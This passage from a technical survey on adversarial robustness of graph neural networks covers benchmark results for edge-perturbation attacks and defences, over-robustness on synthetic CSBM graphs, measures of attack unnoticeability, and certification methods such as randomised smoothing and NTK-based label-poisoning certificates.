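| Projected gradient descent | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Fast gradient attack | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
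| Naive baseline | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.5 |

On Cora, changing a single edge misled an undefended GCN about 30 per cent of the time. The differences between the six serious attacks were mostly small compared with the variation between runs, which was often four percentage points or more. GNNGuard reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 5.0 per cent for evasion and 5.9 per cent for poisoning. With five edges, the average over both settings rose to 17.6 per cent.

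Poisoning worked somewhat better than evasion against undefended models. Nettack's rate with one edge, averaged over three graphs and four models, was 27.76 per cent for evasion and 32.48 per cent for poisoning. The difference is 4.72 percentage points, or 17 per cent in relative terms, although Ngo and colleagues call it a relative increase of 4.72 per cent. Against defended models, evasion worked better, and Nettack's average rate was 32.2 per cent for evasion and 23.6 per cent for poisoning.

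### High-degree nodes and the naive baseline

Attacks succeed much less often on nodes with more links. On Cora, without a defence, three of the strongest attacks succeeded on average against 88 per cent of nodes with one link, 61 per cent of those with five and 6 per cent of those with fourteen.

Mujkanovic and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since they found no relation between a node's degree and the success of attacks on single nodes. However, their attack budget grew with the degree. When the attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, nodes with five links were as easy to attack as nodes with one. Whether a high degree protects a node therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to add edges. An attacker who can easily open fake accounts may be able to add fifty edges, while one who must persuade real users to form links may struggle to add five.

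Against defended models, the naive baseline caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings, which is the most awkward result for designers of attacks. It was best in 26 of the 30 evasion and poisoning settings with GRAND, so much of its success probably comes from that one defence. Against undefended models on homophilic graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks. This fits the degree weights of a GCN, which give little influence to the high-degree nodes that the baseline prefers to connect to.

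Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for the edges an optimised attack would choose and cope less well with others. The attacks in the benchmark were also at a disadvantage because their edges were chosen using a GCN and had to transfer to a different model, while the baseline did not depend on transfer. The baseline's success therefore shows that optimising against the wrong model can help very little, but a careful attacker who knows the defence might still do better.

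Choosing the model settings also mattered. When Ngo and colleagues skipped this step and used fixed settings, misclassification rates changed by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 in some cases. Many published differences between attacks are smaller than that.

### Heterophilic and large graphs

The ranking of attacks changed on Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages. Against undefended models, Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilic graphs, 1.64 out of seven, but the second worst on the heterophilic ones, 5.48. The fast gradient attack improved from 3.10 to 1.92, the best rank on the heterophilic graphs, and the naive baseline improved from 6.27 to 2.33.

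The differences in misclassification rates were just as large. A single edge chosen by the fast gradient attack misled a trained GCN for 62 per cent of the targets on both Squirrel and Chameleon, while Nettack misled it for 2 per cent on Squirrel and 3 per cent on Chameleon. Results from Cora and similar citation networks are therefore a poor guide to which attack is most effective on a graph where linked nodes mostly have different labels.

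Defences are also harder to judge on Chameleon. No attack misled GNNGuard there at any budget, because linked pages have such different features that GNNGuard deletes every edge. An attacker who changes edges can't affect a model that uses none, but the model also loses whatever accuracy the edges could have added. A misclassification rate that counts only initially correct nodes doesn't show this loss.

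RUNG also had very low misclassification rates on the heterophilic graphs. With one edge, attackers misled a trained model for 1.7 per cent of the targets on Squirrel and 1.3 per cent on Chameleon, compared with about 19 per cent on Cora and Citeseer. In an appendix, Ngo and colleagues treat this drop as a sign that RUNG fails on heterophilic graphs. However, a lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded, and their main text ranks RUNG as the best defence there. RUNG may be ignoring most edges, as GNNGuard does, because its penalty also cuts off very different neighbours. When the model trained on the altered graph, the rates were 12 to 14 per cent.

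RUNG is robust but slow to train. Training took 131 seconds on Cora, compared with 2 seconds for GNNGuard. On Pubmed, RUNG took more than an hour to train, and Ngo and colleagues could not complete its attack tests within their time limit.

Most attacks also became impractical on the largest graph, the arXiv citation network with 169,343 nodes. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the naive baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. The fast gradient attack and projected gradient descent, which both work with the full adjacency matrix, ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, while SGA, which searches only the target's surroundings, needed about half a second. Of the three that finished, SGA was the most effective, misleading a trained GCN for 37 per cent of the targets with one edge and for 59 per cent with five.

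### Which attackers GNNGuard stops

GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilic graphs in the 2026 benchmark, but it wasn't among the defences that kept some advantage in the tests of Mujkanovic and colleagues. The main difference between the tests is what the attacker knew. Edges chosen to mislead a GCN tend to join dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes such edges. An attacker who knows this can instead join nodes with similar features or delete genuine links. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get round each defence, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. Their figure of 5 per cent is therefore not evidence against the earlier criticism.

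They also ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models and found little difference from the version computed on a GCN. This is weak evidence of robustness because, as the work on GNNGuard showed, a gradient attack can miss the edges that a defence filters out unless the attacker first adjusts the calculation. The budgets also differed. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed edge changes up to twice the target's degree, while the benchmark allowed at most five, and a fifth of its targets were the nodes with the most links.

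The benchmark result is still useful to someone who expects attackers to copy a published method and run it against a standard GCN. GNNGuard adds little overhead and blocks most single-edge attacks of this kind on homophilic graphs. But its code is public, and Mujkanovic and colleagues took only half an hour to find a way round Jaccard-GCN, which filters edges on the same principle. An operator who relies on attackers not knowing the defence could quickly lose much of its protection.

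## Synthetic graphs on which the correct answer is known

Most of the experiments so far counted an attack as successful when the model's prediction changed. But a changed prediction is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. A person can look at an altered photograph and confirm that it still shows a cat, but nobody can check a rewired citation graph this way. If an attacker replaces all four links of a neural-network paper with links to papers on genetic algorithms, it is reasonable for a model that relies on citations to change its prediction.

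In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated graphs by a known rule so that they could calculate a node's most probable label before and after an attack. When the attacker was allowed many changes to the graph, that label often changed too. They also found that graph neural networks sometimes keep their original prediction after the most probable label has changed.

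### The contextual stochastic block model

The main rule is the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which builds a graph one node at a time.

1. A fair coin decides whether the new node belongs to class 0 or class 1.
2. The node draws its features from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class. The two class means lie $K\sigma$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature.
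3. The node forms an edge with each earlier node of its own class with probability $p$, and with each earlier node of the other class with probability $q$.

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$. Each node has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, almost exactly as in Cora.

The number $K$ controls how much the features reveal. Without the edges, the best possible classifier is right 51 per cent of the time at $K=0.1$, 68 per cent at $K=1$ and 99 per cent at $K=5$. With the edges, these figures rise to 90, 92 and nearly 100 per cent. The edges therefore matter much more at $K=1$ than at $K=5$, where they hardly help.

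The best possible classifier is called the Bayes classifier. It picks the more probable class given the node's features, its edges and the labels of all other nodes. If the two classes are equally large, its log-odds in favour of class 1 are

$$K s+(n_1-n_0)\,\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. The number $s$ locates the node's features on the line between the class means, measured in units of $\sigma$ from the midpoint towards class 1. With the chosen values of $p$ and $q$, the logarithm is 1.44. Every false edge to the other class therefore shifts the log-odds by 1.44, and so does every deleted edge to the node's own class. The partner's own number of links makes no difference.

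For example, a node of class 1 might have three neighbours of its own class, one neighbour of the other class, and typical features ($s=K/2$). At $K=1$ its log-odds are $0.5+2\times1.44=3.38$. Two false edges reduce them to 0.50, and a third makes them negative, which changes the correct answer. At $K=3$ the features contribute 4.5 instead of 0.5, so the attacker needs six false edges to change the correct answer.

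### How often the correct answer changes

For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They used the whole attack budget to add false edges from each new node to nodes of the other class. The table shows the percentage of new nodes for which these edges changed the Bayes classifier's answer.

| Budget | $K=0.1$ | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
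|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 35.9 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 58.5 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 edges | 76.5 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree | 75.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget of the target node's degree plus two. At $K=1$, this budget allows an attacker to change the correct answer for 99.4 per cent of the nodes. This is the share of nodes for which at least one permitted graph has a different correct answer, not the share of permitted changes that have this effect. An attacker who stops as soon as the model errs may never reach such a graph. When Nettack chose the edges and used the whole budget, the correct answer still changed for 90.1 per cent of the nodes.

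### Attacks that change a single edge

This objection largely does not apply to small budgets. At $K=1$, one false edge changes the correct answer for only 9.1 per cent of nodes. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single edge misled a GCN on about 30 per cent of the targets in Cora. If Cora resembled a CSBM with $K=1$, at least two thirds of those successes would be genuine errors, and more than half would be even at $K=0.1$, the least favourable value.

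However, that benchmark was designed to include many nodes with few links or a low margin, whose correct answers are easier to change. Under the formula at $K=1$, if a node's only link is to its own class, one false edge has about a 29 per cent chance of changing the correct answer. The share of genuine errors could therefore be lower than two thirds.

The experiment of Dai and colleagues is also harder to defend. Deleting the single most harmful edge lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about 10 percentage points. In the synthetic graphs at $K=1$, changing one edge changes the correct answer for roughly the same share of nodes. Changing two edges raises that share to 26 per cent, and changing three, about as many as Nettack needed on average to mislead its surrogate on Cora-ML, raises it to 47 per cent.

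### Predictions that ought to change

Comparing a model with the Bayes classifier separates two kinds of failure. Suppose the two agree on the original graph. If an attack changes the model's prediction but not the Bayes classifier's, the altered graph is a genuine adversarial example. If the attack changes the Bayes classifier's prediction but not the model's, the model is over-robust.

A GCN can fail in both ways at the same node. In the earlier example with four genuine neighbours and uninformative features, an attacker needed three false edges to change the prediction if the partners had one link each, but fourteen if they had 99. In a CSBM, the correct answer would change after five false edges, however many links the partners had. Three edges to partners with one link each therefore change the GCN's prediction while it is still correct, whereas after ten edges to partners with 99 links,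 the prediction is wrong but has not changed.

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over all nodes. Call the result $R(f)$, and let $R(f,g)$ be the same average when they count only changes that leave the Bayes classifier's answer alone. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

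The table gives this share as a percentage for $K=1$ and a budget equal to the node's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. GR-BCD is a greedy variant of PR-BCD that uses the victim model's gradients.

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 25.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Graph attention network | 26.6 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
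| GraphSAGE | 26.8 | 15.7 | – |
| Network that ignores the edges | 30.7 | 28.4 | – |
| Label propagation | 11.3 | 5.6 | – |
| GCN with label propagation | 19.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Graph attention network with label propagation | 17.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

All the graph neural networks were over-robust to some degree. Under the weak attack, about a quarter of a GCN's measured robustness came from keeping its answer after the correct answer had changed. Under the strong attacks that share was small, because the GCN usually changed its answer before the correct answer changed or at the same point. This evidence supports the view that strong attacks expose genuine errors, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with Cora.

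The network that ignores the edges is perfectly robust to false edges, since none can change its predictions, but about 30 per cent of that robustness is unwanted.

Label propagation reduces over-robustness by using the known labels of other nodes when it makes a prediction. It ignores the features and repeats the update

$$F\leftarrow\alpha D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, $Y$ holds the known labels and $\alpha$ sets how much each node takes from its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues combined it with a graph neural network by putting the network's predictions into the empty rows of $Y$.

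A GCN is trained on labels but predicts from features and edges alone. If a false neighbour's features resemble those of the target's class, the GCN may not detect that the neighbour belongs to the other class, whereas label propagation can use the neighbour's label. Part of the measured over-robustness may therefore arise because the GCN lacks information that the Bayes classifier has.

Adding label propagation also raised the GCN's accuracy at $K=1$ from 81.2 to 87.6 per cent. Gosch and colleagues say that it doesn't reduce accuracy, but their figures show losses of about one percentage point for the GCN at $K=3$ and above.

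Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. When the attacker added random edges to the other class, label propagation looked like the least robust method at every value of $K$. Once Gosch and colleagues discounted changes that altered the correct answer, label propagation was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. The correction hardly affected the ranking under strong attacks, which is another reason to test a defence with an attack designed for it.

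Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness in this sense need not reduce accuracy. If the available models include the Bayes classifier, then minimizing ordinary errors together with both kinds of robustness failure leads to the Bayes classifier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a model that always agrees with the Bayes classifier can't fail in either way. But it doesn't show that a graph neural network can represent that classifier. At $K=0.1$, the GCN reached 64.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.7 per cent for the Bayes classifier.

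### From generated graphs to real ones

A CSBM is much simpler than a citation network because it has two classes and its edges depend only on class. A real citation can reveal more, for instance if specialists in one method all cite the same paper. A CSBM also produces few nodes with very many links. Gosch and colleagues repeated the tests on a second kind of synthetic graph, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, and found similar over-robustness. This addresses the shortage of highly connected nodes, but not the extra information that real edges can carry.

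It is also unclear which value of $K$ describes a real graph. Someone who reads a paper can usually tell its field regardless of what it cites, which corresponds to a large $K$. Giving a model only a list of words and 140 labelled papers to learn from is closer to the small-$K$ case. Whether an attack has changed the correct answer therefore depends on how much information about the paper is available when deciding that answer.

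The evidence from real graphs is indirect because nobody can calculate their Bayes classifier, and Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness on these graphs a conjecture. They added edges from papers in Cora-ML to similar papers of one other class. For papers with a single link, it took a median of more than ten such edges to change the GCN's prediction. With only 20 training labels per class, the average for such papers was above 40 on all four citation graphs they tested, counting the class that took the most edges to reach. A paper's text might be reason enough to keep the prediction despite 40 false links, but its one genuine link seems unlikely to be. Adding label propagation lowered these numbers while accuracy stayed about the same.

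Another problem with treating the Bayes classifier's answer as correct is that the classifier assumes every edge came from the original rule. A fraudster who fakes links to honest customers is still a fraudster, even if honesty is more probable given the altered graph. In this case, the table of changed answers shows that no model that treats the edges as genuine could have done better, but the lender has still lost money. Over-robustness is a better description when the node itself has changed, as when someone hijacks a social media account and uses it for new purposes, because a model that keeps its old prediction then misses the hijacking.

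### What counts as a small change

These results suggest a problem with the usual practice of limiting only the total number of edges an attacker can change. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues cite the changes in correct answers as one reason they also set a limit at each node.

A count also treats all edges alike. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a new edge by multiplying its weight in a GCN by the dissimilarity of the two nodes. This score measures how strongly the edge disturbs the model, not how far it changes the correct answer. In a CSBM, every false edge to the other class changes the correct answer by the same amount.

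Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution doesn't ensure that the correct answer stays the same either. An attacker can take an edge within class 0 and an edge within class 1 and swap one endpoint of each, which produces two edges between the classes and leaves every node's degree unchanged. Repeating this can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack on synthetic graphs with and without its degree test and found almost the same over-robustness.

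Other researchers have tried to preserve homophily. For node injection, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) measures how closely each node's features match those of its neighbours and adds a penalty to the attacker's objective if the match becomes worse. For edge changes, *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) includes the share of edges within classes in the attack's loss. However, an attacker could rewire one node completely and keep that share constant by adding edges within classes elsewhere. Comparing features can also fail, because the weak attack above chooses nodes of the other class that resemble the target, so it can change the correct answer with little effect on the measure.

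Homophily measures may also miss large attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) found no significant shift towards lower homophily in graphs of how news spreads, even when the attacker could change 25 per cent of the edges. The paper takes this as a sign that the attacks are unnoticeable, but it could equally mean that the measure is insensitive. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* presents a bound on the change in average homophily as a formal guarantee of stealth for BadGraph. The bound is small whenever the attacker changes few edges and little text, but it applies to an average over the whole graph and guarantees nothing about the label of the node under attack.

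Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can evade four such measures, based on degrees, clustering and homophily. Their attacker used projected gradient descent to find four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed, then added the ones that kept the chosen measure lowest. On Cora this cut the measures by 64 to 100 per cent and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. None of the four measures showed a statistically significant change until the attacker had added more than 10 per cent of the original number of edges.

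Jo and colleagues propose HideNSeek, a learned measure. It trains a model on the attacked graph to tell existing edges from random pairs of unlinked nodes, and during training it drops the existing edges that look least plausible. The score is the chance that the model ranks a genuine edge above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Cora, with 10 per cent of the edges changed, the score was 0.87 for projected gradient descent and 0.89 for Metattack. A simple comparison of node features gave 0.81 and 0.84.

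HideNSeek measures whether a defender could find the false edges, not whether the old label is still correct. An easily detected edge can leave the correct label unchanged, and a few inconspicuous edges can change it. Jo and colleagues note that the method of Gosch and colleagues addresses the label directly but is hard to extend beyond synthetic graphs.

*AHSG* (2024) tries to preserve a node's meaning on real graphs by limiting how far an attack can move the representations inside a graph neural network. This doesn't require a known generating rule, but it relies on a neural network to determine what a node means, and that network may itself be vulnerable to misleading inputs.

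## Proofs that a graph model's prediction cannot be changed

When an attack fails to change a prediction, a better attack may still succeed, as the re-tests of GNNGuard and other defences showed. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, argue that defenders should always expect future attackers to break a heuristic defence. A certificate instead proves that no altered graph within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

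A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that it should stay the same. In the synthetic graphs with $K=1$, three false edges could change the correct answer for 47 per cent of the nodes. At such a node, a prediction certified against three false edges could be right before the attack and wrong after it. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the percentage of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

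For very small budgets, trying every possible change is enough to certify a prediction. Dai and colleagues tried every deletion of one edge near the target, so the 70.7 per cent accuracy that a GCN kept on Cora under the worst deletions is also a certified accuracy for that budget. This approach soon becomes impossible with larger budgets. Cora-ML, for example, has about four million pairs of nodes, so there are nearly eight trillion ways to change two edges.

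### Voting on damaged copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing avoids the search by changing how the model makes its predictions. The operator makes many copies of the graph, deletes or adds edges at random in each, and lets the model classify the target node in every copy. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction. If $f$ is the original model and $\phi(G)$ a random copy of the graph $G$, the smoothed model is

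$$g(G)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(\phi(G))=c\big).$$

The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$. It works because a few false edges can affect only some of the copies.

Suppose there are two classes, the operator only deletes edges, each with probability 0.8, and the correct class wins 95 per cent of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker now inserts $k$ edges. The random deletion removes all of them from a share $0.8^k$ of the copies. These copies have the same distribution as copies of the clean graph, so the correct class still wins 95 per cent of them. In the worst case, the attacker wins all the others. The correct class therefore keeps at least

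$$0.95\times0.8^k$$

of the votes, which is 76 per cent for one insertion, 61 per cent for two and 49 per cent for three. The prediction is certified against any two insertions anywhere in the graph, but not against three. Three insertions might still fail to change it, because the calculation assumes that a single surviving false edge always produces a wrong vote.

Even a unanimous vote would certify at most three insertions at this deletion rate, since $0.8^4$ is 0.41, which is below one half. The operator would have to delete more than 93 per cent of the edges to certify ten insertions.

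The same noise protects much better against an attacker who deletes edges. If the attacker deletes $k$ edges, the noisy copies of the attacked graph have the same distribution as those noisy copies of the clean graph in which the noise happened to delete the same $k$ edges. Such copies make up a fraction $0.8^k$ of all the clean graph's copies. In the worst case, all of the 5 per cent of votes that are wrong come from these copies, so the wrong class gets at most $0.05/0.8^k$ of the votes after the attack. This bound is 47 per cent for ten deletions and 58 per cent for eleven, so the prediction is certified against up to ten deletions.

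Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against deletions is also useful when attackers mostly add edges. An operator may receive a graph that already contains false edges, and deleting those edges would recover the clean graph. If the vote on the received graph is 95 per cent, and the attacker added no more than ten edges, the smoothed model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph. The limit of two insertions still applies to future attacks on a clean graph. A successful attack would usually leave a much closer vote, giving the operator a weaker certificate or none.

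When the noise both adds and deletes edges, the worst case takes more work to find. Let $p_-$ be the probability that the noise deletes an edge and $p_+$ the probability that it adds a missing one. The attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$. Only these $r_a+r_d$ entries of the adjacency matrix distinguish the two graphs. If the noise has flipped $q$ of them in a copy of the clean graph, that copy is

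$$\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{p_-\,p_+}{(1-p_-)(1-p_+)}\right)^{q}$$

times as likely to come from the clean graph as from the attacked one. The worst possible model that still wins 95 per cent of the votes on the clean graph places its correct votes where this ratio is highest, because those copies are rarest after the attack. The operator fills the groups of copies in that order until they hold 95 per cent of the clean votes, then adds up how often the same copies occur after the attack. If the total is more than half, the prediction is certified. There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, however large the graph is. An earlier method could require a number that grew with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

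The operator can only estimate the vote by sampling, so the calculation uses a cautious lower estimate. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies for their certificates, which hold with 99 per cent confidence. Certifying every test node in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

### What the noise costs

Earlier certificates of this kind flipped every entry with the same probability. This works badly on graphs because almost all entries are zero. With a probability of 1 per cent, each paper in Cora-ML would gain about 28 random edges on top of the six or so it has. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore chose separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. In one experiment they deleted 40 per cent of the edges but added each missing edge with a probability of only 0.00002.

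Heavy deletion still removes information that the model needs. At a rate of 0.8, a paper with four links loses all of them in 41 per cent of the copies. In Bojchevski and colleagues' experiments on Cora-ML, accuracy fell as they added more noise to the edges. Ignoring the edges altogether lowered a two-layer network's accuracy on Cora by about 24 percentage points. Deleting 80 per cent of them should reduce accuracy by less than that, but how much less depends on how well the model learns from the remaining edges.

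Noise in the features affected accuracy far less. Bojchevski and colleagues compared settings for a GCN on Cora-ML and found that accuracy on clean data varied by at most 2 per cent, and that moderate noise improved it. The table shows how many word changes they could certify, averaged over the nodes.

| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of adding a word | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
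|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row uses deletion-only noise, as in the worked example, and has the same imbalance. The average of 2.14 additions is close to three, the limit even when the vote is unanimous. All these budgets are small compared with that of the GAIM attack described earlier, which changed about 28 words in each of about 25 documents.

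Predictions were harder to certify against changes to edges than against changes to features, and hardest against added edges. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph. A graph attention network had the most certified nodes when the attacker changed features, but APPNP, which spreads predictions along edges much like PageRank, had the most when the attacker changed edges.

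### Relaxations and shared budgets

Smoothing uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any graph neural network. Convex relaxation instead uses the calculations inside a particular model. Certifying a prediction means showing that its classification margin stays above zero for every permitted change. The smallest margin is hard to compute exactly, partly because words are either present or absent and partly because of the ReLU. The relaxation makes the minimum easier to compute by allowing the attacker extra options.

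For example, a word may then be half present. If the attacker can move the input of a ReLU anywhere between −1 and 1, the relaxation also allows any output between the true curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation lets the attacker choose any value from 0 to 0.5. If the margin stays positive against this stronger attacker, it also stays positive against the real one. If it doesn't, the prediction may still be safe, but the method can't prove it.

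Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothing with two earlier certificates on Cora-ML. The first, by Zügner and Günnemann, covers changes to node features for an ordinary GCN. Smoothing did slightly better than this certificate when the attacker removed words and worse when the attacker added them. The second covers changes to edges for models based on PageRank. Smoothing certified many more predictions than this certificate against edge deletion on 50 test nodes. However, smoothed models tend to be more robust than the originals, so the differences in these results are partly due to the models and not just the certificates.

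A certificate for one node assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget on that node, so adding up separate certificates is too pessimistic when many nodes share a budget. Suppose that each of 100 papers has a certificate against four word changes, and that no word influences more than one of the 100 predictions. An attacker with ten changes could exceed the certified budget at any one paper, so the separate certificates give no guarantee against this attacker. But changing a prediction takes at least five word changes, so a single altered graph can change at most two of the 100 predictions.

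In general, the separate certificates give the left side of

$$\sum_v \min_{G'}\mathbf 1\big[f_v(G')=f_v(G)\big]\;\le\;\min_{G'}\sum_v\mathbf 1\big[f_v(G')=f_v(G)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction for node $v$ stays the same and 0 otherwise. The right side uses one altered graph $G'$ for all nodes, which is what an attacker on the whole graph has to do. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) computes a lower bound on it. For each node, the method counts only changes in the part of the graph that can influence that node's prediction, then finds the division of the budget that could do the most damage. The gain should be largest for models with few layers on sparse graphs, where distant predictions depend on different nodes.

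### Certificates for poisoned training data

All the certificates above assume that the model learned its weights from clean data. Robustness to poisoning is harder to certify because each possible change to the data leads to a different trained model. Two papers from 2024 deal with this by studying very wide networks, where the result of training has a simple description.

As the layers grow wider, a network that starts from suitably scaled random weights behaves more and more like a method with a fixed measure of similarity between nodes, the neural tangent kernel:

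$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\big\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j\big\rangle.$$

It is large if a training step that changes the output for node $i$ also tends to change the output for node $j$. If training uses the soft-margin loss, which penalises a labelled node whenever its margin is below 1, the infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel. For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$, its prediction for node $v$ is the sign of

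$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{vi},\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes, training determines the weights $\alpha_i$, and $C$ is a setting that limits them.

The certificate is easy to compute by hand when $C$ is so small that every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote weighted by similarity. Suppose a test node has kernel values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with three labelled nodes of its own class, and 0.2 and 0.1 with two of the other. Ignoring the common factor $C$, the vote is $1.4-0.3=1.1$ in favour of its class. Flipping the label of a node in that class subtracts twice the node's kernel value, so the worst single flip leaves 0.1 and the worst two leave −0.9. The prediction is therefore certified against one flipped label but not two.

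With a larger $C$, flipping a label also changes the weights. In the trained model, a labelled node has $\alpha_i=0$ if its margin is above 1, $\alpha_i=C$ if its margin is below 1, and a value between 0 and $C$ only if its margin is exactly 1. These conditions can replace the training step in the attacker's problem. Adding on/off variables for the cases turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which efficient solvers exist. The solver looks for the permitted change that moves the prediction furthest towards the other class. If the prediction keeps its sign under that change, it is certified.

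In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) apply this to flipped labels. A label takes only two values, so they can rewrite the problem without approximation. For an infinitely wide network, the result is exact, so if the solver doesn't certify a prediction, it has found flipped labels that would change that prediction. They also derive a collective version, in which the attacker must choose one set of flips for all test nodes.

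Flipping a single label can do a lot of damage when labels are scarce. On the Karate Club network, a small social network often used as an example, one flip could reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50 per cent. A GCN without the ReLU was much more robust on this network, but the ranking of models varied between datasets. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that, for most models, certified robustness stopped falling over a range of medium budgets, a pattern that earlier attacks had not revealed.

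*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies models against poisoned features and against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes the test node as well as the training data. Feature changes alter the kernel, so the problem contains products of two unknown numbers. Gosch and colleagues replace each kernel value with the range it could take under the permitted changes. This is again a relaxation, so it can fail to certify predictions that are safe. When they compared the certificate with an actual attack, the two nearly agreed for small feature changes but differed more for larger ones.

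They tested the method on parts of Cora-ML and WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia pages, keeping only the two largest classes and ten labelled nodes from each. Some predictions remained certified even when the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node. All the graph neural networks had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the edges. On synthetic graphs, extra edges improved certified accuracy against small feature changes, because connections average them out, but reduced it against large changes, because connections spread them to more nodes.

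These certificates are practical only for small sets of labels. With 20 labelled nodes, the program of Gosch and colleagues has 541 variables, 40 of them binary, and must be solved again for each test node. The certificates also apply only approximately to networks of ordinary size. The difference between the outputs of a network of width $w$ and those of an infinitely wide one shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$. The constant of proportionality is unknown, but without it the difference is 0.52 for the 64 hidden units of a typical GCN and 0.09 for 10,000, while training aims for a margin of 1. The certificates are therefore better suited to comparing model designs than to guaranteeing the predictions of a standard GCN.

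### Bounds on average behaviour

Some theoretical results describe a model's average behaviour and don't certify any particular prediction. Abbahaddou (2025) links a model's expected robustness to its weight matrices in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, building on his 2024 paper with colleagues. Expected robustness averages over graphs and the changes made to them, so a model can score well while some nodes remain easy to attack.

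The weights affect how much a feature attack can change the model's output. If each of two layers can stretch a vector to three times its length, a small change in the features can grow ninefold. A matrix with orthonormal columns never makes a vector longer. Abbahaddou's model, GCORN, is a GCN whose training pushes the weight matrices towards this form. Using the theory as a design rule in this way doesn't require the bound to be tight.

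In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) ask whether robustness on training graphs carries over to new ones. Their bound applies to models that label whole graphs. Let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of $n$ training graphs whose margin can fall to $\gamma$ or below under attack. Except in one borderline case, the error rate under attack on new graphs is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

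$$\hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{l^2K(B+\epsilon)^2\beta^{2l}\lVert w\rVert^2+\ln\frac{n(l+1)}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right).$$

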